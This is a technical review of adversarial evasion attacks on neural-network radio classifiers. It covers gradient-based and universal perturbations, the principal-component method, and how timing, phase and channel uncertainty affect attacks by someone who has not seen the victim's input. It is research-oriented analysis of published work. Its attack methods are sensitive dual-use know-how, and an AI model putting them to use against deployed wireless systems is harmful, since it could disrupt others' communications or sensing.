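# Evasion attacks when the attacker does not know the victim's exact input

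## What an attacker may know about the victim's input

An evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output by changing the data it receives, without changing the model or its training data. The attacker usually adds a small, calculated signal, called a perturbation, to the victim's input, which is the exact data that the model processes. Researchers first studied such attacks mainly on image classifiers, and many of the standard algorithms compute a perturbation for one particular image. To use these algorithms, the attacker must have that image.

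Radio offers a plain example of a victim whose input the attacker does not have. Every digital transmitter uses a modulation, a scheme for encoding bits in a wave: BPSK switches the wave between two phases, QPSK between four, and QAM16 between sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. A modulation classifier, today usually a neural network, takes a short stretch of received signal and outputs the name of the scheme. Receivers use it for surveillance or as a step before demodulation, according to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025). Suppose now that a second transmitter, the attacker's, sends a perturbation at the same time. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the signal that reaches the receiver as

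r = H_tr x + H_ar δ + n

Here x is the legitimate signal as it leaves its transmitter, δ is the perturbation as it leaves the attacker's antenna, and n is random noise at the receiver. H_tr is the channel from the transmitter to the receiver, meaning how the signal's strength and phase change on the way, and H_ar is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Both are diagonal matrices, so each multiplies every sample of its signal by a complex number whose size scales the sample and whose angle shifts its phase. A limit on the total power of δ limits the energy the attack needs and keeps it hard to notice. The equation has no term for timing because Kim and colleagues assume that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the signal.

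The entries of r are I/Q (in-phase/quadrature) samples, pairs of numbers that record the wave's amplitude and phase at successive moments. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) attacks a classifier that takes 128 of these pairs, or 256 numbers, at a time.

### Power and goals

Engineers compare radio powers in decibels (dB), where 0 dB means equal power, 10 dB ten times the power and 20 dB a hundred times. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the legitimate signal divided by that of the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two companions to it for attacks: the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). Multiplying PSR by SNR cancels the signal power and leaves PNR, and in decibels the product becomes a sum:

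PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB]

If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise (SNR = 10 dB) and the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power (PSR = −10 dB), the perturbation is exactly as strong as the noise (PNR = 0 dB). Sadeghi and Larsson treat a perturbation at or below that level as more or less imperceptible to the receiver. At an SNR of 20 dB, the same PSR gives a PNR of 10 dB, so the perturbation is ten times as strong as the noise. A PSR or PNR is therefore hard to interpret without the SNR. Both ratios also depend on where the power is measured, because the perturbation weakens between the attacker's antenna and the victim's.

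An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce the particular wrong output that the attacker chose and therefore needs more power. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a network that tells ten radio devices apart by small flaws in their hardware. When the attacker knew the input, an untargeted attack at a PSR of −30 dB cut the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. A targeted attack at the same PSR made the network attribute only 21.3% of packets to the chosen device. Raising that share to 98.9% took a PSR of −5 dB, which is more than 300 times the power.

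### Model, channel and input

The fast gradient method, a common and quick way of computing a perturbation, needs three separate pieces of knowledge. It works on the loss L, a number that is high when the network, with parameters θ, gives a poor score to a label y. Write r₀ = H_tr x + n for the victim's input before the attack. The method replaces the loss near r₀ by a straight-line approximation:

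L(θ, r₀ + H_ar δ, y) ≈ L(θ, r₀, y) + (H_ar δ)ᵀ ∇L(θ, r₀, y)

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the input increases. In an untargeted attack, y is the true label, and the attacker picks δ so that H_ar δ points along the gradient and raises the loss. In a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants, and H_ar δ points the opposite way. To do this exactly, the attacker needs the model parameters θ, the channel matrix H_ar and the input samples r₀. An attacker without r₀ does not know at which point to take the gradient, and the gradient at another signal may point in a different direction.

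The literature often uses "white-box" for all three. Sadeghi and Larsson use it for full knowledge of the classifier, and list synchrony with the transmitter and knowledge of the exact input as further assumptions. For Kim and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the network, the input at the receiver "and consequently" the channel from attacker to receiver. Their equation does not support that inference, because the input r₀ contains H_tr but not the attacker's channel H_ar. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), the white-box attacker has the receiver's weights and the exact state of the channel. Ma and colleagues use the term for knowledge of the model and the dataset. NIST, the US standards institute, separates an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), but puts several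 kinds of knowledge under one heading.

The loose usage leads Ma and colleagues to the doubtful inference that a grey-box or black-box attacker (one with partial or no knowledge of the victim system) cannot have the input that an input-specific perturbation requires. They therefore leave input-specific methods out of their grey-box and black-box tests. But an attacker can know the model without knowing the input, or the input without knowing the model, and radio researchers have tested both cases. Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation, one fixed signal meant to work on most inputs of a kind, for an attacker who knows the network but not the input. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) starts with an attacker who knows the victim's exact input but not its network, and later drops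 the assumption about the input as impractical.

An attacker who lacks the model normally trains a surrogate model, computes the perturbation on it and relies on the perturbation to work on the victim's model too. In Kim and colleagues' surrogate study, the victim is a radio that listens for a background transmission and sends only when it finds the band idle. The attacker records the band and infers the labels from the victim's behaviour. If the victim transmits, its classifier must have output "noise", and if it stays silent, "signal". But the recordings come through the attacker's own channel, so they differ from the victim's inputs, and the surrogate trained on them is a less accurate copy of the victim's model.

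### Why a radio attacker does not have the samples

An attacker who uploads a picture to an image classifier chooses the picture, so they can take as long as they need to compute the perturbation and add it before sending the file. The service may still resize or compress the file, but the attacker knows the original image and controls every pixel they submit.

Over the air, an attacker does not know the victim's exact input. Someone else chooses the message, the signal reaches the victim through a channel (H_tr) that differs from the attacker's own, and part of the noise arises inside the victim's receiver. Recording the signal first does not help, because the victim has already received those samples by the time the attacker computes a perturbation, which then lands on whatever comes next. For these reasons, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against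 DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* that methods built for images do not carry over trivially to radio.

Between having the samples and knowing nothing there are several intermediate positions:

- The exact samples. The attacker has r₀ and can take the gradient at the right point.
- A related signal. The attacker receives the same transmission at another place, through another channel and with other noise, and uses that recording in place of r₀. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal is in a similar position, since it has x but not H_tr x + n.
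- The class but not the samples. The attacker knows, say, that the victim will receive QPSK, but not which bits. If a 128-sample window holds 16 symbols of two bits each, more than four billion bit sequences fit the description, before any variation in channel and noise.
- Sample data of the same kind. The attacker has other signals, recorded earlier or produced with their own equipment, and hopes that what works on those will work on the next one.

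These kinds of knowledge have no strict ranking, because a recording made through a very different channel may be less useful to the attacker than a large set of samples that resemble what the victim receives.

Whatever else an attacker knows about the input, its timing may be uncertain. An attacker may know a signal perfectly and still not know where the victim's 128-sample window begins, in which case each element of the perturbation falls on the wrong sample. Phase causes a similar problem. Bahramali and colleagues let the perturbation arrive with a random phase shift relative to the signal, because keeping the two aligned in phase at the receiver would require close coordination with the people under attack.

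### Where the perturbation enters

What the attacker doesn't know about the victim's input depends largely on the attacker's position. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguishes three positions. In its scenario, an eavesdropper runs a modulation classifier on other people's transmissions, so the attacker trying to evade the classifier may be a transmitter protecting its privacy.

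With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation to the classifier's input inside the eavesdropper's own processing chain. The attacker knows the exact input, including the effects of the channel and the receiver, and nothing distorts the perturbation afterwards. This is a worst case for the classifier. In experiments by Flowers and colleagues, a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power pushed accuracy below random guessing, while Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to have the same effect. Direct access is less convincing as a description of a real attack, because someone who has broken into the receiver's processing chain has simpler ways to cause trouble.

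In the position called "self protect", the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal before sending. Signal and perturbation then share one channel, and the equation becomes r = H_tr (x + δ) + n. The transmitter is the attacker here, so it knows x exactly and can easily align δ with it. It does not know what happens after the signal leaves the antenna, which includes the channel, the noise, any error in the eavesdropper's estimate of the carrier frequency, and the point at which the eavesdropper starts cutting the signal into windows. The friendly receiver must also still be able to decode the message. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a design of this kind, the eavesdropper also filters the received signal before classifying it.

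Flowers and colleagues use the term "cover" for a perturbation that comes from a separate emitter and meets the signal only at the eavesdropper's device. They had in mind one well-powered unit shielding several small transmitters, but a hostile jammer could transmit from the same position. The emitter's operator may not know the message, the channel it travels through, the noise or the timing, and also doesn't know the channel from the emitter to the victim unless it can be estimated. A friendly operator could in principle receive the message in advance, but a hostile one cannot expect to. Flowers and colleagues left this case to later work, noting that the perturbation would have to still work when shifted in time.

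Where an experiment adds the perturbation does not determine what the attacker knows about the input. Ma and colleagues add theirs directly to the classifier's input, a spectrogram (a picture of the signal's frequencies over time), but compute it from other packets, so their attacker does not know the input. Adding the perturbation directly also means that it avoids the distortions of a real transmission. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still uses the older definition of the attack, in which the attacker computes a perturbation for a given input and adds it to that input. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* assumes perfect timing and frequency synchronisation, and explicitly claims only a weakness in the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out over the air.

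The cases below differ in what the attacker does not know. If an experiment has several versions, the last column lists everything the attacker does not know in at least one of them.

| Case | Task of the victim's model | Withheld from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen signal (Sadeghi and Larsson) | Name the modulation | The input; the model; the timing |
| Unknown input and unknown channel (Kim and colleagues) | Name the modulation | The input; the exact channel from attacker to receiver; the model |
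| Same transmission received elsewhere (Kim and colleagues) | Detect whether a band is in use | The victim's own reception of the signal; the model |
| Transmitter perturbing its own signal (Flowers and colleagues) | Name the modulation | Noise; frequency error; the start of the victim's window |
| Late or misaligned perturbation (Ma and colleagues) | Identify the transmitting device | The packet; the model; signals from the victim's devices; exact alignment |
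| Perturbation that changes each time (Bahramali and colleagues) | Decode messages or name the modulation | The input; the relative phase; the model |
| Live speech | Recognise speech | Words that the speaker has not yet said |
| Images shown to software agents | Choose an action from a screen and a request | The rest of the screen; the user's request |

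## Why a perturbation made for one input can work on another

The straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient method also gives an estimate of what an attacker loses by not having the victim's input. To leave the channel out of the calculation, let δ now be the perturbation as it arrives at the victim's model, and let g be the gradient of the loss at the victim's true input. To first order, the perturbation changes the loss by

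g·δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θ is the angle between δ and g. An attacker who has the true input points δ along g, so cos θ = 1. An attacker who has to guess computes the gradient at some other input and points δ along that. Then θ is the angle between the two gradients, and the gain in loss shrinks by the factor cos θ.

Suppose the input has only two numbers and the loss gradient at the victim's input is g = (3, 4), which has length 5. A perturbation of length 0.1 along g raises the loss by 0.5. If the gradient at the guessed input points along the first axis, the attacker sends δ = (0.1, 0) and the loss rises by only 0.3. The angle θ between the two gradients is about 53 degrees, and its cosine is 0.6. To raise the loss by 0.5, the attacker must make δ longer by a factor of 1/0.6. Power grows with the square of length, so this takes 2.8 times the power, an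 increase of 4.4 dB. In general, the attacker needs 1/cos²θ times the power.

| Angle between the gradients | Share of the gain kept | Power needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 87% | 1.3 times (1.2 dB) |
| 45° | 71% | 2 times (3 dB) |
| 60° | 50% | 4 times (6 dB) |
| 80° | 17% | 33 times (15 dB) |
| 90° | none | no power suffices, to first order |

Beyond 90 degrees the perturbation lowers the loss, and extra power makes matters worse for the attacker.

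A smaller gain in loss does not always mean fewer wrong outputs, because the model's output changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) uses the margin of an input, which is roughly its distance from that boundary. For a two-class model, the output flips when ‖δ‖ cos θ exceeds the margin, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and θ is its angle from the most effective direction. A perturbation three times as long as the margin can therefore be off by 60 degrees and still succeed, while one only 1.5 times as long fails with the same error.

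### When the class is enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point where the attacker applies it. A linear classifier with two classes is the extreme case. It computes a score s = w·r + b from the input r, and outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Write y = +1 for A and y = −1 for B. The usual loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)), and its gradient is

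g = −y w / (1 + exp(ys))

The denominator depends on the input but is always positive, so it changes only the gradient's length. The gradient points along −w for every input of class A and along +w for every input of class B, so the attacker needs to know only the input's class.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked such a classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They limited how much each pixel could change instead of limiting the total power, so their perturbation follows the signs of the weights. The attack uses only two perturbations, one for the 3s and its negative for the 7s.

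If the attacker does not know the class either and adds −εw/‖w‖ to every input, every score falls by ε‖w‖. This flips the predicted label of class A inputs whose score was below ε‖w‖, but only moves class B inputs further from the boundary. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier was initially accurate, a fixed perturbation succeeds on at most half the inputs, however strong it is.

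With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights w_k, and the direct way to move an input from class l to class t is along w_t − w_l. An attacker who knows only that the input belongs to class l does not know which t is nearest. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, aimed at the average of all the other classes instead. To apply this to deep networks without using any sample images, they removed the nonlinear steps and treated what remained as one large linear classifier.

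Their tests on VGG-16, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, measured the effect of each shortcut. The attack changed the output on 99.4% of images when it used the gradient at the true image and aimed for the nearest class. Aiming for the average class lowered this to 96.2%. Replacing the true gradient with that of the stripped network lowered it to 46.0%. Part of this much larger drop is due to the crude stripping rather than the missing input. On handwritten digits, the second shortcut did not reduce the success rate, which was 81% before it and 87% after.

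### Errors of phase and timing

The cosine rule also applies when a radio attacker has the right perturbation but cannot deliver it exactly. Each I/Q pair is a point in a plane, and a carrier-phase error of φ rotates every pair by φ. The whole 256-number perturbation is then at an angle φ to the gradient it should follow, so its gain is multiplied by cos φ. The gain is halved at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, and at 180 degrees the perturbation helps the victim. If all phases are equally likely, the average gain is zero to first order.

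A delay τ shifts the phase of a component of frequency f by 2πfτ, so the component keeps cos(2πfτ) of its contribution. A component with a period of eight samples keeps 71% of its contribution after a delay of one sample and none after two. After four, its contribution is negative. The whole perturbation keeps the average of these cosines, weighted by the power at each frequency. If the perturbation has equal power at every frequency the samples can represent, the cosines cancel after a delay of one sample and the first-order gain disappears. A perturbation concentrated at low frequencies tolerates much longer delays.

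These frequencies are relative to the centre of the band. The delay also rotates the carrier's phase, which is far more sensitive to delay. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency Wi-Fi uses, a path just over 3 cm longer than the attacker expected rotates the whole perturbation by 90 degrees.

### How much random noise achieves

An attacker can add noise without knowing the input, the model or the timing, so noise is the natural baseline. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. Noise has a random direction, so by symmetry each squared cosine averages 1/d, including the one for an axis along the gradient. The modulation classifier's input has 256 dimensions, so noise achieves on average 1/256 of the squared gain of a perfectly aimed perturbation of the same power, which is 24 dB less. A typical random direction is equally likely to be about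 86 or 94 degrees from the gradient, so the mean gain is zero.

The estimate is linear, so it holds only for small perturbations. Flowers and colleagues measured a gap of only 8 dB with direct access, which may be smaller than estimated because their perturbation was too strong for the estimate to hold.

An attacker whose single precomputed signal does better than 86 degrees on most inputs has a clear advantage over a noise jammer, even without seeing those inputs.

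### The universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such signals exist for image classifiers. They call a vector v universal if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ ρ

Here k(x) is the model's output for the input x, and P is the probability over inputs of the kind the victim receives. The limit ξ caps the size of the perturbation, and ρ is the success rate the attacker wants, which the original writes as 1 − δ. The second condition compares the model's output for the perturbed input with its output for x, not with the correct label, so changing a wrong label to the right one also counts as success.

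To find v, the attacker needs the model and a set of sample inputs:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take a sample x. If x + v already gets a different output from x, go on to the next sample.
3. Otherwise, compute the smallest extra perturbation that carries x + v over the decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v is now larger than ξ, replace it by the nearest vector within the limit. With a limit on power, this means scaling v down.
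5. After each pass through the samples, measure the share on which v succeeds. Stop when it reaches ρ, or else make another pass.

The procedure does not look for the smallest or the best universal perturbation. The perturbations added for different samples can partly cancel each other, which slows the growth of v. *Fast-UAP* (2019) speeds it up by preferring additions that point in a similar direction to the current v. The result also depends on the order of the samples. By shuffling it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five perturbations for the same network, with cosines of at most 0.1 between any two, so a network has many universal perturbations rather than a single weak direction.

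The original experiments used six image networks of the time and 10,000 sample images, and changed each pixel by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed the output in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the network. With only 500 samples for 1,000 classes, the success rate on one network was above 30%. Researchers have since made universal perturbations for object detection and image segmentation, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), and for text classification and image retrieval, according to *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026).

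On a network called CaffeNet, the universal perturbation succeeded on 85% of images and random vectors of equal power succeeded on 10%, which shows how much the inputs have in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions of the smallest successful perturbations for many images and found that most of these directions lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random vector from the 100 most important dimensions of that space succeeded on 38% of new images.

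### The principal-component method

If gradients at different inputs share a direction, an attacker can compute it directly. Sadeghi and Larsson did this for modulation classifiers. They compute the gradient of the loss at each of N sample signals, scale each gradient to unit length, and use the results as the rows of a matrix X. The attacker then sends the first right singular vector of X, scaled to the permitted power. This perturbation lowered accuracy more than the iterative algorithm's did.

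To see why, look for the unit vector u with the largest average squared cosine to the gradients:

(1/N) Σ (u·n_i)² = uᵀ S u, with S = XᵀX / N

The matrix S is symmetric, so its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … form a set of perpendicular axes, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … Any unit vector u can be written as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Then uᵀSu = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …, a weighted average of the eigenvalues, which is largest when all the weight is on λ₁. The maximum is therefore at u = v₁, which is also the first right singular vector of X.

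The eigenvalue λ₁ is the perturbation's average cos²θ over the samples. It is 1 for a two-class linear classifier, and it approaches 1/256 with enough samples if the gradients point in all directions equally. With few samples it is misleadingly high. For N = 50, it is at least 1/50 even if the gradients have nothing in common. The attacker should therefore measure the alignment on inputs not used in the calculation. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean from the data. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm lists no such step, and adding it would do harm here because, if all gradients were identical, subtracting their mean would leave only zeros.

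The calculation does not determine the sign of v₁ because it uses squares, so v₁ and −v₁ score equally well and the software may return either. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, point out the same ambiguity in a related method for images, which uses the responses of a hidden layer instead of the loss and reached a 60% success rate on one network from 64 sample images. The sign can determine whether the attack works. If every input is QPSK and all gradients point the same way, one sign raises the loss on every input and the other lowers it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes directions of this kind in image networks, where moving one way makes the network favour a class and moving the other way makes it reject that class. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm does not test the sign, but an attacker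 can do so by trying both v₁ and −v₁ on spare samples and keeping the better one.

The squares also hide the fact that an attacker who cannot see the input cannot choose the perturbation's sign or size to suit it. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, prove that v₁ is the best direction under a smoothness assumption, but the quantity they maximise lets the sign and size vary from input to input. Dohmatob and colleagues' guarantee for the leading eigenvectors allows this too, because it counts an input as fooled if any permitted step along the direction works, forwards or backwards. For a fixed signal, the direction with the largest average gain is the mean of the gradients, which can be quite different from v₁. In the two-class linear example with equal classes, the normalised gradients average to zero, while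 v₁ is the direction of w and flips half the inputs. Neither calculation maximises the success rate itself, so the attacker has to measure that rate.

Lei and colleagues compared the methods at equal strength on neural networks that decode error-correcting codes. For one network and code, the decoder got one message block in 50,000 wrong without an attack. The error rate rose to one in 9,800 with random noise, one in 640 with the iterative universal perturbation, and one in 340 with the principal-component version. When the attacker knew the input, a single gradient step raised it to one in 170 and repeated steps to one in 26. The absolute figures are doubtful. The paper limits the perturbation's length to a thousandth of the signal's, which is a millionth of its power, but also describes the limit as a thousandth of the energy, and random noise at either level should hardly affect the decoder.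 The order of the methods fits the cosine rule, since universal perturbations caused more errors than noise but fewer than perturbations made for the exact input.

### A ceiling for one fixed perturbation

The two-class limit of one half generalizes to a linear classifier with K classes and scores w_k·r + b_k. A fixed perturbation δ adds the same amount, w_k·δ, to the score of class k for every input. Let c be the class that gains most. An input already assigned to c stays there, because no other score rises by more. If the perturbation is strong enough, all other inputs end up in c too.

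Now suppose that the K classes are equally common. If every output is c, an untargeted attack succeeds on all inputs except those that truly belong to c. The success rate is therefore

1 − 1/K

The ceiling is 50% for two classes, 91% for the eleven modulations in Sadeghi and Larsson's dataset, and 90% for ten devices. Success levels off at 90% in Ma and colleagues' tests, and more power does not raise it further. For 1,000 image classes the ceiling is 99.9%, so it does not explain why the original universal perturbations stopped at 78% to 94%.

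If the classes are not equally common, the ceiling is 1 minus the share of class c, so an attacker does best by pushing every input into a rare class. An attacker who knows each input's class can avoid this limit by using a different perturbation for each class. The ceiling also doesn't apply to targeted attacks, which can succeed on every input by sending it to c. It may not hold for a nonlinear network either, because the same perturbation could move inputs of class c to another class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbation sent most images to a handful of dominant labels rather than to one.

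### Where the first-order account fails

The cosine rule treats the gradient as constant along the whole length of the perturbation. If the gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, the rise in loss is at least

‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ − (β/2) ‖δ‖²

Increasing the power to make up for a poor direction also increases the possible error. At 60 degrees, doubling the length of δ restores the first term but makes the second four times as large. The 1/cos²θ factor is therefore most reliable when it is small. At 90 degrees the first term is zero, so whether the loss rises or falls depends only on curvature, and an attack may succeed even though the rule implies that it cannot.

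Real networks are less linear than the linear explanation suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's outputs along a gradient-based direction and saw nearly straight lines. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces a network passes through and found more along such directions than along random ones. It concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. This is a reason not to rely on the cosine rule for exact predictions, but a loss made of many short linear pieces can still rise steadily if their slopes are similar.

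Some models have no usable gradient. Lei and colleagues attacked decoders that turn each received value into a hard 0 or 1 at one stage, so a tiny change to a value either has no effect or flips that bit. They averaged the loss over small random disturbances of the input and used the gradient of that average.

Training can also remove the shared directions. Gupta and colleagues computed input-specific perturbations for a network that reads handwritten digits, then drew random vectors from the five directions that these perturbations most shared. The vectors changed the output on 36% of images, compared with 1.7% for a network trained on perturbed images. Such training makes a network harder to fool by any method, so the drop alone does not show that the directions disappeared. But the perturbations for the second network were also spread more evenly over many directions, which leaves less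 for a single fixed signal to exploit.

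## A modulation classifier whose input the attacker has not seen

Sadeghi and Larsson published their attack on modulation classifiers in 2018. They first assumed the attacker knew the exact input, then called that impractical and attacked the same classifier without it. *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning in Cognitive Radio Enabled Internet of Things* credits them with introducing evasion attacks to wireless communication, and *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* still described their universal attack in 2025.

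Their dataset, RML2016.10a, contains 220,000 signals of 128 I/Q samples each. The signals use eleven modulations at twenty signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB, with about 1,000 signals for each combination of modulation and ratio. According to Flowers and colleagues, the dataset's creators generated the signals in software and passed them through a simulated channel. Each symbol lasts eight samples, so one signal covers 16 symbols.

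The victim network, VT-CNN2, has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the signal, and two fully connected layers, which turn the results into a score for each modulation. The network trains on half the signals and is tested on the other half. The data and the network's code were public, which let later researchers attack the same network.

### With the exact input

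The fast gradient method uses all the permitted power, even when less would be enough, and an untargeted version doesn't check which wrong class is closest. Sadeghi and Larsson changed both:

1. For each modulation, compute the gradient of the loss for that label at the victim's input. Moving against this gradient makes the network favour that modulation.
2. Find how far to move by bisection. Start with the range from zero to the maximum length and test the midpoint. If the output is wrong, keep the lower half of the range, otherwise the upper half. Repeat until the range is small enough.
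3. Send the shortest perturbation found for any modulation.

Halving the range ten times reduces it to about a thousandth of its original size. Bisection assumes that a perturbation that succeeds at one strength also succeeds at any greater strength, but this may not hold for a nonlinear network. For one QAM16 signal, Flowers and colleagues found that a very strong perturbation succeeded by a smaller margin than a weaker one.

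When the perturbation was as strong as the noise (PNR = 0 dB), the network misclassified every signal at all three SNRs that Sadeghi and Larsson tested. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still lowered its accuracy significantly.

This attacker knows both the signal and the noise in the victim's input. The smallest successful perturbation moves the input just past the decision boundary, so different noise could push it back. Flowers and colleagues therefore argue that such perturbations will not work reliably over the air.

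### Without the exact input

For the universal attack, Sadeghi and Larsson gave the attacker a set of labelled sample signals and used the first principal component of the signals' loss gradients as the perturbation, as derived in the previous section. At a PSR of −10 dB, this single perturbation roughly halved the network's accuracy, lowering it much more than Gaussian noise of the same power did.

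Sadeghi and Larsson give the perturbation's strength as PSR for this result, but as PNR for the total misclassification achieved with the exact input. The two perturbations have equal power only if the SNR is 10 dB. In the paper's text and captions, they give an SNR of 10 dB for the run times of the universal attacks, but none for the accuracy curves of those attacks. If the curves were also measured at 10 dB, then at equal power the attacker with the exact input caused an error on every signal, while the attacker without it halved the accuracy.

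Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, compared attacks on the same dataset but a different network, with the same limit on the change to any one number in the input. An attack that takes ten gradient steps from the exact input cut the network's accuracy to 20.4%. A universal perturbation from the older, iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cut it to 42.6%. Noise causes some of the errors in both cases, because half of the dataset's SNR levels are below 0 dB, where the network makes many errors even without an attack.

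In the same experiments, Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested another input-specific attack. It reduced accuracy to 14% when computed on the victim's own network, and to between 32% and 37% when computed on one of four other networks. Not having the model therefore left accuracy about 20 percentage points higher, and not having the input made a similar difference. The comparison is rough because the attack algorithms differ.

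### Run time

With 50 sample signals at an SNR of 10 dB, the older universal algorithm took 20.5 seconds at a PSR of −10 dB and 30.5 seconds at −20 dB, where the perturbation is weaker. The principal-component method took 0.3 seconds at every perturbation power, because the power only scales its result.

Neither method would be fast enough to respond to a single signal. At eight million samples per second, the rate in a simulation by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 128 samples last 16 microseconds. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, so speed matters mainly if they have to recompute it often, for instance because the channel keeps changing.

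### A shifted perturbation from another network

Sadeghi and Larsson then tested an attacker who knew neither the model nor the timing. They computed a universal perturbation on a surrogate model with only fully connected layers. They then shifted it circularly by a random number of samples, so that samples leaving one end of the window re-entered at the other, and added it to VT-CNN2's inputs. The shifted perturbation was nearly as effective as an unshifted one computed on VT-CNN2 itself.

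Zhang, Fu and colleagues later saw a similar tolerance to a change of model. They transferred four attacks from surrogate models to another network, and the universal perturbation lost the least effectiveness.

The tolerance to shifts looks surprising, because a perturbation aimed at one particular gradient can lose its whole first-order gain after a delay of one sample. But the principal-component method aims at what many gradients have in common. Let T be a circular shift, and let S be the matrix of average products of the normalised gradients from the previous section. Suppose that a signal is equally likely to appear at any shift, and that shifting a signal simply shifts its gradient. Then shifting all the gradients leaves S unchanged, so TᵀST = S, and

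(Tv₁)ᵀ S (Tv₁) = v₁ᵀ (TᵀST) v₁ = v₁ᵀ S v₁ = λ₁

Every shifted copy of v₁ therefore has the same average squared cosine to the gradients as v₁ itself. A real network meets the two conditions only approximately, but they are plausible for this task. Flowers and colleagues found that moving the start of the window hardly changed a similar network's accuracy on unperturbed signals.

The argument doesn't guarantee success, because it uses only the average squared cosine, which is the same for a perturbation and its negative. A wave with a period of eight samples becomes its own negative after a shift of four, so it can work at every shift only if both signs cause errors, presumably on different signals.

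Universal perturbations also seem to concentrate their power at particular frequencies. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found dense peaks in the spectra of their perturbations. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (DeSmet, Girard and colleagues, 2023) designs a time-invariant attack directly through its frequency spectrum. A circular shift changes the phase of each frequency component but not its strength.

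A circular shift is a fair model of bad timing if the attacker sends the 128-sample perturbation over and over without a gap, because every window of 128 samples then contains a circularly shifted copy. If the attacker sends it once and it arrives 32 samples late, a quarter of it misses the window, which a circular shift does not model. In both cases, the test leaves out delays of a fraction of a sample, rotation of the carrier's phase, and drift between the two radios' clocks.

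Input-specific perturbations are more sensitive to timing. On the same dataset, Flowers and colleagues had a transmitter add perturbations to its own signal at a PSR of −12 dB. Shifting the classifier's window by four samples, half a symbol, raised accuracy by 20%. This shift left each element of the perturbation on the signal sample it was made for, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson's did not.

### What the attacker still knew

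Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits, but they add the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. The legitimate signals in the dataset have passed through a simulated channel, but the perturbation bypasses it and arrives with exactly the power and phase the attacker intended. Flowers and colleagues therefore classify the experiment as direct access. Kim and colleagues later used the input-specific attack as a benchmark and added a channel between the attacker and the receiver.

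The attacker's sample signals also came from the victim's dataset, so they had the same modulations, sample rate, channel model and noise as the signals under attack. Even in the black-box version, as Flowers and colleagues describe it, the attacker has the whole training dataset. The universal attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) likewise starts from inputs collected at the victim's receiver. A real attacker would have to collect or simulate its own signals, which may differ from what the victim receives.

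The 2018 experiment supports only the claim that an attacker does not need to know the particular bits and noise in a signal if they have labelled examples of the same kind of signal and can deliver the perturbation undistorted.

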